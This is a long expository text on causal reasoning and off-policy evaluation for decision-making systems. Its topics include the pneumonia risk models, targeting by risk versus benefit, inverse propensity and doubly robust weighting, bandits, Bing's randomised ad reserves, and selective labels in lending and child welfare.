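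The researchers did not use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they couldn't see what similar errors the networks contained. They preferred logistic regression, which also treated asthma as protective but let them change the weight on asthma by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and nobody had noticed those two effects in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

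Changing the weight on asthma prevents a recommendation that doctors know is dangerous, but it does not estimate the risk for people with asthma who stay at home. The data may include few such people, which is a failure of overlap, so the new weight has to come from medical knowledge. Deleting the asthma column would not solve the problem either, because the model could partly reconstruct it from wheezing and other recorded signs. Caruana recommends keeping such columns in a model that experts can read and edit.

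### When high risk and high benefit diverge

Many programmes select people by their risk if nothing is done. An agency can often estimate this risk from records that predate the programme, without running an experiment. Selecting by risk works well if the people at greatest risk also benefit most from the programme.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) describes an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in New York, in which a random selection received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. A policy of concentrating on the students least likely to apply did very poorly. The best policy began with students who had an intermediate chance of applying. The colleges could have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone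 by reminding half the students in this order.

A simple model fitted these results well. It assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, a student's chance of applying rises from 5% to 7%, from 50% to 60%, or from 95% to 97%, so students near 50% gain the most. The model needed an accurate prediction of what each student would do without a reminder, but only a small amount of causal information from the trial. It did better than a flexible method that estimated effects directly from students' characteristics, because those estimates were noisy.

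The relationship between risk and benefit varies between programmes. Liu and colleagues discuss an American scheme that required training for the people a model predicted would stay unemployed longest. The predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the scheme helped. Sharma and Wilder compared risk and benefit in five randomised trials of grants to poor families in India, job training, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but their gains varied widely for reasons other than risk.

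Sharma and Wilder found that choosing people by estimated benefit did substantially better than choosing by risk when the estimates were good. But to get estimates that good, they had to give the model part of the outcomes in advance. With only the available features, most of the trials could not support accurate estimates of who would benefit. An agency with a small trial and a few basic facts about each person may therefore have no usable ranking by benefit, even though benefit is the right target.

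An agency may also want to help the worst-off even if others would gain more from the same money. Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral reason for choosing by risk, but want agencies to argue for it openly instead of assuming that choosing by risk is efficient. Concern for the worst-off does not always favour choosing by risk, because enrolling the people at highest risk does little for equality if the programme cannot help them. When Sharma and Wilder gave extra weight to gains among high-risk people, choosing by benefit still usually did better, provided the model could estimate benefits reliably.

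### The case for requiring causal reasoning

Kern and colleagues argue that reliable decision algorithms need causal reasoning, whatever method the developer uses. They start from the idea that a decision is an intervention. To decide on a visit, a hospital has to compare what would happen with and without it. But its records contain only the outcome of the option it chose, so it needs assumptions to fill in the other one. The developer should therefore write down the causal quantity the decision depends on, and then show that the data can identify it under assumptions that fit the case. The developer should ask whether there are enough data for a precise estimate only after that, because without identification even a very precise estimate may be of the wrong quantity.

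Developers who skip these steps still depend on causal assumptions. A hospital that visits everyone with a predicted risk above 30% assumes either that visits do not affect the predicted outcome or that it already knows how the benefit of a visit varies with risk. People are unlikely to notice when a feedback loop makes an unstated assumption false.

Kern and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be reliable, by which they mean safe and robust in use. They accept that a model built without it may perform well, but they regard such a model as a heuristic. Their argument concerns what users can expect when conditions change, so a few successful predictive systems would not refute it.

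They consider a causal approach mandatory where decisions directly affect safety, health or legal outcomes. For music recommendations or marketing offers, they consider it helpful but often not strictly necessary, although companies such as Spotify use causal methods because they improve results. They also think a causal approach can be harmful when its assumptions are pure speculation. For example, a marketing team might assume it has recorded every confounder, credit a promotion with an entire rise in sales, and be more confident in that conclusion than it would have been with a simple correlation.

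The advice is hardest to follow in high-stakes cases, where Kern and colleagues say unverifiable causal assumptions should be a red flag against deploying a system. No dataset can verify the absence of unmeasured confounding, so a strict reading would rule out nearly every medical or legal system trained on ordinary records. A more practical reading is that developers should find out how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the decision. Feedback also makes it harder to separate high-stakes cases from low-stakes ones. One bad song recommendation does a listener little harm, but a recommender that trains on data it has influenced can repeat the error for millions of people.

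### Decisions that need only a prediction

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that many important decisions do not need a causal estimate. It compares a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the second needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather and its benefit in the rain is already known.

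Write a for the action, y for the outcome and u for the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂y)(∂y/∂a)

The term ∂u/∂a is the direct value of the action, such as staying dry under an umbrella. It depends on the outcome y, so the decision-maker has to predict y. The last factor, ∂y/∂a, is the causal effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so the problem is purely one of prediction. A rain dance has no direct value, so only the causal term remains.

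The paper's main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year suffers the pain of the operation and gets little of the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, who had one of these operations in 2010. Between one and twelve months afterwards, 4.2% of them died, but the rate was about 24% among the 10% the model rated most at risk. In a simulation for the whole of Medicare, giving high-risk patients' operations to eligible patients at medium risk avoided 10,512 futile procedures a year. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

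This reasoning assumes that surgery does not affect whether patients die in the period studied. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month partly because the operation might have caused them. They also assume that the benefit of surgery depends only on how long the patient will live. High-risk patients might have had more painful joints and therefore more to gain, so the researchers checked how often patients had seen doctors about joint pain, received physiotherapy or had injections. None of these varied significantly with predicted risk. The check is indirect, but it supports Kern and colleagues' point that a prediction-based decision still depends on causal assumptions.

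A feedback loop can turn a prediction problem into a causal one. Weather stations record rain whether or not anyone carries an umbrella, but many institutions have less complete records. Kleinberg and colleagues treat bail as a prediction problem, because a judge's decision depends on whether a defendant would commit a crime if released. Courts learn this only about the defendants they release, so their records have selective labels. When a model guides those decisions, the records include ever fewer outcomes for the kinds of people it rates as dangerous.

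A programme that works may also make the predicted event less likely. Liu and colleagues discuss a project in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless so it can offer them cash. They suggest that prediction is enough if the cash is so effective that differences between recipients hardly matter. But cash that effective will also lower recipients' recorded risk, as follow-up care does for hospital patients. To retrain its model, the project would then have to estimate the risk without the cash, which its records would no longer show directly.

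### Good decisions from inaccurate effects

Even when an action affects the outcome, a decision-maker may not need to know by how much. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that a decision depends only on which side of a threshold the effect falls. Suppose the hospital wants to visit any group in which visits prevent at least 10 returns per 100 patients. If it estimates 18 for patients on complex medication, when the truth is 30, it will still correctly visit them. If it estimates 9 for patients living alone, when the truth is 15, it will wrongly leave them out, even though this error is smaller, because the estimate falls below the threshold.

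A large set of confounded records can therefore lead to better decisions than a small experiment with unbiased but noisy results. In *Causal Classification* (2022), Fernández-Loría and Provost extend this reasoning to models that predict only the outcome. An effect estimate often subtracts one prediction from another and so contains the errors of both. If each prediction has an independent standard error of 3 points, their difference has a standard error of about 4.2. Predicting the outcome alone can work better when outcomes and effects are correlated, when data on one option are scarce, or when a different threshold can offset some of the bias. In a real online advertising application, outcome predictions worked very well for choosing who should see an advertisement.

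However, the correlation has to run in the right direction. People likely to buy a product may also be the easiest to persuade, but pneumonia patients with asthma had a low recorded risk because treatment helped them so much. In *Commentary on "Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same"*, McFowland (2022) objects that practitioners generally cannot tell whether a model's bias will help or harm their decisions. He adds that a threshold can turn a trivial difference in estimates into an unfair difference in decisions. If a lender estimates that minority customers are very slightly more likely than others to respond profitably to an advertisement for a high-interest loan, it might show the advertisement only to them.

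Sharma and Wilder's trials offer some support for using biased estimates. They imitated confounding by removing treated people with the largest estimated effects and untreated people with the smallest. Even when this bias was fairly severe, choosing whom to treat by estimated benefit often beat choosing by risk, as long as the estimates were good without the bias. They tested only this one artificial pattern, and a real institution's records may contain other kinds of bias.

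Fernández-Loría and Provost assume that the decision-maker does not re-estimate the policy after each decision, and they still recommend experiments for evaluating it. Both points matter when decisions shape later data. Suppose nurses have been visiting the frailest patients in each group, so the records understate the benefit of visits without changing which groups pass the threshold. If the hospital then lets patients book their own visits and healthier people tend to book, the next records will overstate the benefit. The heart failure group, where visits prevent only 4 returns per 100 patients, might then appear to pass. The hospital could detect this change in bias by offering some visits at random.

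## Randomising and recording decisions to evaluate new policies

If a policy never takes an action, its records cannot show what that action would have done. Bottou (2013), in *Computational Advertising & Causality*, illustrates this with an imaginary search engine that receives two queries equally often and can show one of three advertisements. These are the true click rates:

| Query | "Cheap jewelry" | "Cheap automobiles" | "Engagement rings" |
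|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap diamonds" | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| "google" | 2% | 2% | 2% |

At first the engine picks advertisements at random, and users click on 4% of pages. The engineers then fit a model with a single feature, whether the query and the advertisement share a word. The average click rate is 4.5% when they do and 3.75% when they don't, so for "cheap diamonds" the engine now shows only the two advertisements containing "cheap". This excludes the advertisement for engagement rings, the best of the three, and clicks fall to 3.25%. When the engineers retrain on the new data, the model's predictions look more accurate because the data no longer include the case it got most wrong.

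If the engine had kept choosing at random for 10% of pages, the rings would have stayed in the data, and a better feature could have identified them. Clicks would then have reached 5.5% on the other pages and 5.35% overall. The 0.15-point difference is the loss from *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions that the current model does not rank highest.

### What to record at each decision

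Exploration is little use to later analysts unless the system records, for each decision, the context, the options, the action chosen, the probability of choosing that action (its propensity) and the outcome.

The recorded context is everything the policy used to decide, with its values at that moment, because a later value, such as a customer's cash balance a month on, may already reflect the decision. The list of options shows whether a new policy could have chosen something else. For example, it distinguishes an advertisement that lost the auction from one that was never eligible. The recorded action has to be what the person actually received, and the propensity has to be the probability of that final action. Outcomes have to be measured over a fixed period, such as 30 days, and recorded even when nothing happened.

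Propensities are much easier to log when a decision is made than to reconstruct later. At Netflix, a randomised policy chooses the artwork for a small share of members' traffic, and the system logs the exact probability of each choice. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, consider this the most important ingredient of offline estimates that track live results. Logging propensities is hard in the advertising systems that *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes, where caching and audience targeting change the ranking model's choice afterwards, so the final action often has no logged or even well-defined propensity.

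### Weighting the records of an outreach programme

Consider an invented agency that offers outreach to some of the 1,000 people on its books. It gives each of the 400 people with high need an 80% chance of outreach and each of the 600 with low need a 20% chance. Suppose the results match the true success rates exactly:

| Need | Outreach | People | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
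| High | Yes | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| High | No | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Low | Yes | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| Low | No | 480 | 336 | 70% |

Of the 440 people who received outreach, 58% succeeded, compared with 64% of the 560 who did not receive it. Because need is a confounder, outreach looks harmful even though it helped people at both levels of need.

Weighting corrects this by having each person represent all the similar people who could have received the same action. A high-need person with outreach had an 80% chance of getting it and so counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. A low-need person with outreach had a 20% chance and counts as 1/0.2 = 5. If everyone received outreach, we would expect 160 × 1.25 + 96 × 5 = 680 successes, or 68%. If nobody did, we would expect 24 × 5 + 336 × 1.25 = 540, or 54%, so outreach raises success by 14 percentage points.

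The same reasoning works for any policy π. Write μ(x, a) for the average outcome of action a in context x, and p(a | x) for its propensity under the old policy. The value of π is

V(π) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π(a | x) μ(x, a)

The records contain action a in proportion to p(a | x) instead of π(a | x). Multiplying and dividing by the propensity gives

V(π) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × μ(x, a)

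This is the average, over the old policy's data, of the outcome multiplied by the ratio in brackets. With n logged decisions, the estimate is

V̂_IPW(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [π(a_i | x_i) / p_i] y_i

Statisticians call this *inverse propensity weighting*, and using it to judge a new policy on an old policy's data is one form of *off-policy evaluation*. The estimate is unbiased if the logged propensities are right and the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take in the same context. It doesn't require modelling how context affects outcomes, which helps a lot when the context has hundreds of features.

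The agency can also use the same records to answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting them. For a policy of offering outreach to all the high-need people and nobody else, the estimate is (160 × 1.25 + 336 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 62%. The current policy achieves 61.6% but makes 440 offers, 40 more than the new policy would.

### Rare actions and clipped weights

Suppose the agency had given low-need people only a 2% chance of outreach. About 12 of the 600 would have received it, and each would count as 50 people. One more success among them would raise the estimate for treating everyone by five percentage points.

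For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate μ, the variance of one person's weighted result is μ/p − μ², where p is the propensity. Among low-need people, lowering the propensity from 0.2 to 0.02 raises this variance from 3.36 to 39.36. The standard error of the estimate for all 1,000 people then grows from about 4.7 to 15.4 percentage points, and the agency would need about eleven times as many people to bring it back down to 4.7.

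Chance can even produce impossible estimates. If 16 low-need people happened to receive outreach and 13 of them succeeded, the weighted estimate would be 650 successes in a group of 600. *Self-normalised* weighting avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people, which gives 13/16, or 81%, for that group. Bottou and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the old policy left some cases unexplored. If no low-need person had received outreach, the self-normalised estimate for treating everybody would be 50%, which is the rate for high-need people alone.

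Their remedy is *clipping*, which discards any record whose weight exceeds a limit R. This makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a limit of 20, the agency would discard the records of all the low-need people who received outreach, and its estimate for treating everyone would fall from 68% to 20%. Some engineers cap large weights instead of discarding the records. A cap of 20 would give an estimate of about 39% on average, which is still far too low.

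The size of the bias need not remain a mystery. After the agency discards those records, the remaining weights average 0.4, which means that the data cover only 40% of the cases under the new policy. In the other 60%, the success rate must lie somewhere between 0 and 100%. The true value is therefore between 20% and 80%. In general, if outcomes range from 0 to M, Ȳ is the expected clipped estimate and W̄ is the expected clipped weight,

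Ȳ ≤ V(π) ≤ Ȳ + M(1 − W̄)

Bottou and colleagues report this range, which they call the inner confidence interval, separately from the uncertainty due to a limited sample. Engineers can reduce the sampling uncertainty by collecting more data in the same way, but if the inner interval is wide, they should change the randomisation, because more of the same data would not narrow it.

### Adding a model of the outcome

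Another way to reduce the noise is to predict the outcome of every action and use the weights only to correct the predictions. If m(x, a) is the predicted outcome, the value of a policy can be split into two parts:

V(π) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π(a | x) m(x, a) + Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π(a | x) [μ(x, a) − m(x, a)]

Analysts can calculate the first part directly for the people in the records. The second part is the model's average error, which they can estimate by weighting. Together these give the *doubly robust* estimate:

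V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ_i { Σ_a π(a | x_i) m(x_i, a) + [π(a_i | x_i) / p_i] [y_i − m(x_i, a_i)] }

Suppose the agency's model wrongly predicts that, with outreach, 60% of high-need people and 75% of low-need people succeed. The model's estimate of the success rate if everyone received outreach would then be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 75% = 69%. The 320 high-need people who received outreach had 32 fewer successes than predicted, and dividing by their 0.8 chance of receiving it gives −32/0.8 = −40. The 120 low-need people who received outreach had six more successes than predicted, and dividing by their 0.2 chance gives 6/0.2 = 30. The net correction is −10 per 1,000 people, or −1 percentage point, which brings the estimate to the correct 68%.

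"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is accurate if the analyst has either a good model of outcomes or a good model of the past policy, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. If a programming mistake had recorded every propensity as 0.5, plain weighting would give 51.2%. The doubly robust estimate would still be accurate with a correct outcome model, because that model's errors would average zero however the agency weighted them. With both the wrong outcome model and the wrong propensities, the doubly robust estimate would be 63.8%.

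When the system logs its propensities correctly, the main benefit is lower variance, because large weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole outcomes. With a perfect outcome model, the agency's standard error would fall from 4.7 points to 2.5 at a propensity of 0.2, and from 15.4 to 7.0 at 0.02.

### A/B tests, exploration and bandits

Companies usually compare policies with an A/B test, which assigns people at random to one of two complete policies and compares the results. This can capture effects that build up over weeks, such as users getting tired of advertisements. But engineers have to build the new policy in full before testing it, and many experiments have to share the same traffic. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports that 58% of the payment company's A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of experimentation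 a year.

With a small amount of random exploration, engineers can evaluate many policies from the same records, including policies they have not deployed. A *contextual bandit* also adjusts its choices during the experiment. It observes a context, picks an action, sees only that action's outcome and updates its estimates. A simple version picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the best estimated outcome.

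| Method | Cost | Speed | Ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Both policies fully built; a large share of traffic | Usually weeks or months per comparison | One group may get the worse policy until the test ends |
| Small random exploration | Slightly worse decisions in a few cases | New policies can be judged from existing records | A few people always get an action that looks worse for them |
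| Contextual bandit | Falls as the algorithm learns | Adapts after each outcome or batch | Early participants bear most of the risk, and a badly chosen outcome can quickly steer everyone wrong |

A bandit gives fewer people the actions that seem to work badly, but this makes its records less useful later. As its estimates become more certain, the propensities of those actions shrink, which recreates the problem the agency had with a 2% chance of outreach. Some bandits choose the action with the highest optimistic estimate instead of drawing at random, so they leave no propensities to weight by. An operator who wants to evaluate other policies afterwards should set a minimum probability for each acceptable action and log the probabilities as they change.

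Whether randomising is ethical depends mainly on what people might lose. Even for recommendations, *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) points out that users are unlikely to put up with a stream of random items. A lottery for outreach is easier to defend if the agency can reach only 440 people, because randomising changes who gets a place without reducing the number of places. A hospital could not defend sending pneumonia patients with asthma home at random, but it could randomise between two treatments that its doctors consider acceptable, or randomise admission only among patients close to the threshold. It could then use the data to evaluate only policies that differ from the current one within those limits.

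### In what sense a bandit is already causal

Researchers who work on bandits seldom draw causal graphs, but their algorithms learn from interventions. Bottou and colleagues write a contextual bandit as two equations:

a = π(x, ε)

y = r(x, a, ε′)

Here ε is the algorithm's random draw and ε′ stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The algorithm chooses the action using only the recorded context and ε, so no unrecorded factor can influence both the action and the outcome. The average outcome of action a in context x therefore estimates E[Y | do(a), x]. With ordinary records, the same estimate requires the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influences both.

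*Reinforcement learning* extends this to sequences of decisions, where each decision can change the situation for the next. An online learner acts and observes the results, so it too learns from interventions.

This guarantee does not hold if caseworkers overrule the algorithm after talking to a client, because whatever they noticed in the conversation becomes a confounder. Contextual bandit methods also assume that actions do not affect future contexts, which is false when a bank's high interest rate leaves a customer short of cash. Reinforcement learning can represent that effect if its description of the customer includes the cash balance, but it may then learn to gain reward by changing people, which is a separate problem.

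Treating a whole system as a bandit can also discard useful knowledge. Engineers who modelled Bing's advertising system this way would treat every combination of advertisements and prices as a separate action. They could not use the fact, which proved valuable at Bing, that users never see the internal scores that produced each combination.

### Randomised reserves at Bing

Bing ranked advertisements by a score, roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted probability of a click. An advertisement needed a minimum score, called a *reserve*, to appear in the "mainline" positions above the search results. Advertisements that scored below the reserve could still appear in the sidebar.

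The reversal in Bing's click records came up when engineers were considering whether to use the top advertisement's predicted click probability to predict clicks on the second. If the split figures are right and a strong top advertisement does draw clicks away from the one below, the extra input would make the model more accurate. But it would also lower the scores of second advertisements on shopping searches, so more of them would miss the reserve and drop into the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues conclude that Bing would probably lose clicks and money by adopting the more accurate model. The engineers could change the reserves to compensate, but the click records don't show how the whole system would then perform.

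An experiment on the reserves could answer that kind of question. For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied the mainline reserves by a random number with an average of 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate what would have happened with a different average multiplier ρ*, they gave each page the weight

w_i = p(m_i; ρ*, σ) / p(m_i; 1, σ)

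where m_i is the page's multiplier, p is the density of the random multipliers, and σ = 0.3 sets their spread. To imitate reserves 18% lower, for example, a page with a multiplier of 0.6 counts about 2.2 times, and a page with a multiplier of 1.2 counts about half.

The team checked this case against a separate set of pages on which they had lowered the reserves by about 18%. The estimates closely matched the measured number of mainline advertisements, clicks and revenue, but became much less certain outside the range that the random multipliers had explored. The experiment caused little disruption, with slightly more mainline advertisements than on pages without randomisation and no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

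The team could also use the same records to work out what would happen if each type of query had its own reserve. In another experiment, with 12 million pages, they also randomised how much click predictions influenced the ranking. They could not have reliably chosen that setting by simulating users with the click model, because the setting was meant to compensate for the click model's errors.

### Using the causal graph to narrow the estimates

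Users see the advertisements on a page but not the scores or reserves behind them. In the causal graph, every path from the reserve to a click passes through the set of advertisements shown, so two reserves that would produce the same page would also produce the same clicks. The analyst can therefore weight each record by the probability of the page instead of the probability of the exact reserve.

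Suppose a system picks one of four reserves with equal probability, and the two lowest always produce the same page. Ordinary weighting would evaluate a policy that always uses the lowest reserve by keeping a quarter of the records and giving each a weight of 4. Weighting by the page would keep half the records and give each a weight of 2. When Bottou and colleagues reanalysed the 22 million pages this way, the inner intervals shrank, and they could estimate the effects of a much wider range of reserves without new data.

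This works only if the weighting variable blocks every path from the intervention to the outcome. Weighting by the page alone is not enough to estimate revenue, because the scores also affect the price of each click, so the team included the prices of the clicked advertisements. They also used predictions of the outcome to reduce noise, which they note is the same technique as doubly robust estimation. For example, when comparing two versions of the system, they could subtract the usual click rate for the time of day, because click rates varied far more over the day than between the versions.

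### When advertisers slowly react

All these estimates assume that users and advertisers do not react to the change. Advertisers, though, watch their results and adjust their bids. An A/B test can easily divide users into groups, but it cannot cleanly separate advertisers, because a single auction can involve advertisers from both groups.

Bottou and colleagues propose an alternative borrowed from physics. They imagine that Bing changes a setting θ so slowly that advertisers always have time to settle on new bids, and then ask how a very small change would shift that equilibrium. Suppose advertiser a values each click at V_a, and that a bid of b_a brings Y_a clicks at a total cost of Z_a. A rational advertiser chooses the bid that maximises V_a Y_a − Z_a. At that point, an extra click costs exactly what it is worth:

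V_a = (∂Z_a/∂b_a) / (∂Y_a/∂b_a)

If a slightly higher bid would bring 100 more clicks for an extra $150, the advertiser must value a click at $1.50. Bing cannot randomise bids to measure these changes in clicks and cost, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they made. But the ranking depends on the bid multiplied by the score, so randomising the score has the same effect on the page. Bing can still calculate prices from the real bids.

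Once the values are known, the equilibrium conditions for all the active advertisers form a set of linear equations. Solving them shows how each bid would respond to a small change in θ. The full effect on an outcome Y, such as clicks or revenue, is then

dY/dθ = ∂Y/∂θ + Σ_a (∂Y/∂b_a)(db_a/dθ)

The first term is the immediate effect, which the reserve experiment could measure, and the sum is the effect of the advertisers' reactions. A higher reserve might raise revenue at first but lower it once advertisers change their bids.

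The method works only for small changes and for advertisers with enough data to estimate their values. It leaves out newcomers the change might attract, and it cannot predict what advertisers will do if no bid gives them a satisfactory return. Bottou and colleagues validated the reserve estimates on live pages, but they did not test the equilibrium analysis in a comparable way, presenting it as a framework. They suggest extending the analysis to users' reactions, which would need separate experiments on how people respond to better or worse advertisements.

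### How well the estimates match live tests

Egg compared off-policy estimates with a year of completed A/B tests at Adyen, where a recommender adjusts payment requests to make banks more likely to approve them. The company's existing policy made random choices only for a small share of payments, so its engineers worked out the propensities from that traffic. Estimates from plain and self-normalised weighting had correlations above 0.8 with the live results every week. The correlation was negative for estimates from an outcome model alone and close to zero for doubly robust estimates.

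Egg attributes both failures to a poor outcome model. This explanation fits the first failure better than the second, because a poor outcome model should not bias the doubly robust estimate when the propensities are right. It can add noise, but a correlation near zero may also be a sign of a fault elsewhere. Plain weighting benefited from Adyen's size, since its variance mostly disappeared after about a million transactions, which is more cases than many hospitals and public agencies will ever have.

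A high correlation means the estimates rose and fell with the live results, but they could still be consistently too high or too low. Adyen therefore uses the estimates to decide which policies to A/B test. Egg worries more about wrongly rejecting a good policy than about wrongly keeping a bad one, because the A/B test can catch only the second mistake.

Netflix's results also support using the estimates as a filter. Kong and colleagues tested three changes to how Netflix chooses artwork for five kinds of display. One gave the models information about the content of each image, another replaced five separate models with a single one, and the third did both. In the weighted offline estimates, the combined version did best overall, with gains of 1.1% to 5.7% on three displays and little change on the other two. Only this version improved significantly in the live test, where it raised Netflix's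 main measure of discovery by 0.127%. The single model without image information had offline gains of 2.2% and 1.7% on two displays but no significant live improvement. The offline estimates correctly identified the best version but poorly predicted how much the overall measure would rise.

Recent work uses the same weights to make live tests cheaper. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that a test's random assignment is itself a logging policy. If the old and new policies would both show a user the same item, the user's response adds noise but reveals nothing about the difference between them. Jeunen weights each outcome by

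[π_new(a | x) − π_old(a | x)] / p(a | x)

which is zero whenever the policies agree. If two deterministic policies differ on only 10% of cases and the test divides traffic equally, this can cut the variance to about a tenth, assuming that outcomes are equally noisy everywhere and the true difference is small. The saving depends on the policy affecting the outcome only through the action in that case. A user whose earlier recommendations differed might respond differently to the same item today.

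In *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, Gupta and Maji (2026) also change which actions the test samples. They prove that, for a given outcome model, the best probability for each action is proportional to the difference between the two policies' probabilities of choosing it, multiplied by the typical size of the model's error. In simulations, their best design matched the accuracy of a balanced A/B test while using 39% to 51% as much traffic. Such a test collects little data on actions that both policies choose equally often, so its records would be less useful for evaluating a third policy. Gupta and Maji keep a small probability of sampling every action, which preserves some overlap for later evaluations but produces large weights.

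## Learning from past decisions that were not randomised

Most institutions have to learn from decisions that nobody randomised. Judges, doctors and caseworkers often rely on facts that never reach the database, so analysts have no logged propensities to weight by. They need an assumption to replace randomisation, and a way to detect when that assumption is false.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

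Suppose a lender approves 60% of its applicants and 10% of those default. The recorded defaulters are 6% of all applicants, and nobody knows whether the refused 40% would have repaid. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if all the refused applicants had repaid, to 46%, if they had all defaulted. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

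*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on records of approved loans estimates whether someone will repay given that a human expected them to. This is a narrower target than whether any applicant will repay. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in laboratory testing, hiring, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

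The one unknown is the default rate of refused applicants. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how several kinds of evidence can narrow its possible range. The simplest is a judgement about how much refused applicants differ from approved ones. If they would default at least as often as approved applicants but no more than twice as often, the rate among all applicants is between 10% and 14%. The repayment records cannot show that this judgement is wrong. To test it, the lender would have to approve some applicants it normally refuses and see whether they repay.

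Another kind of evidence is a *proxy*, an outcome that the lender can observe for everybody and that usually agrees with the missing outcome. Suppose 20% of refused applicants default on a credit card, and 5% of approved applicants default on either the card or the loan but not both. If that 5% also held for refused applicants, between 15% and 25% of them would have defaulted on the loan, which puts the overall rate between 12% and 16%. This assumption fails if being refused a loan makes people rely more on their cards. A jump in card defaults soon after refusals would be a warning sign.

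Differences between loan officers also help if the lender assigns applications to them at random. Suppose one officer approves 40% of applicants, of whom 5% default, and another approves 80%, of whom 12.5% default. With equal caseloads, they produce the same totals as before. The strict officer's files are consistent with any overall default rate from 2% to 62%, but the lenient officer's only with 10% to 30%. Both officers saw the same mixture of people, so the true rate must lie between 10% and 30%. If the two ranges had not overlapped, the lender would know that something was wrong, perhaps that the officers had been picking their own cases.

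### Adjusting for recorded confounders

To get a single figure instead of a range, analysts usually assume that the records contain every confounder. Refused applicants, if given loans, would then default as often as approved applicants with the same features. The adjustment formula relies on this assumption. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) uses the same assumption to build a *counterfactual risk assessment*, a model that predicts risk under one specified decision, usually to do nothing, instead of under past practice.

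Their example is a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate a family. The data cover more than 30,000 calls, with over 1,000 features each, and the outcome is another call about the family within six months. The county has this outcome for every family but, as with the asthma patients, a standard model underestimates the risk for those who usually get help. The counterfactual model learns only from calls that the county did not investigate:

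E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, no investigation]

This equation needs overlap and no interference as well as a full record of confounders.

Coston and colleagues compared the two models in three ways. The standard model looked better when judged against the recorded outcomes, and the two looked about equal on uninvestigated calls alone. The counterfactual model did better on a doubly robust estimate for all the calls, which also showed that the standard model underestimated risk. In artificial data where the researchers knew both potential outcomes, the doubly robust estimate came closest to the truth, and testing against recorded outcomes led to the wrong choice of model.

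The doubly robust test relies on the same assumption as the counterfactual model, so it can't reveal a missing confounder. Suppose call workers investigate when they hear fear in a child's voice, and the database has no field for that. Uninvestigated families will then be safer than investigated families with identical records, and the counterfactual model will underestimate risk too. Later decisions by people who had learned more provide a better warning, so Coston and colleagues looked at children whom social workers placed outside the home after an investigation. If the county investigated only the highest-scoring half of calls, the standard model would miss nearly half of these children and the counterfactual model would miss 27%. This check is independent of the hotline records, but any bias in the social workers' decisions will affect it.

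The choice of outcome also affects judgements about fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without tutoring. Everyone who gets tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. The exam results make the model look unfair to boys, because many of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. In experiments, existing methods for equalising a fairness measure on recorded outcomes sometimes widened the gap between groups when the same measure was calculated on counterfactual outcomes.

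More recent work extends this kind of evaluation to places with no outcome data, such as a county considering another county's model. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for both past decisions about whose outcomes to record and differences between the two populations. It still assumes that recorded features account for those decisions.

### Decision-makers who disagree

Courts often assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so, and some judges release more defendants than others. A *leniency design* uses these differences in place of randomised decisions. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss their court date. A strict judge releases 60, of whom nine do. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 comparable, so the extra 20 releases account for the extra seven missed dates:

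(16% − 9%) / (80% − 60%) = 35%

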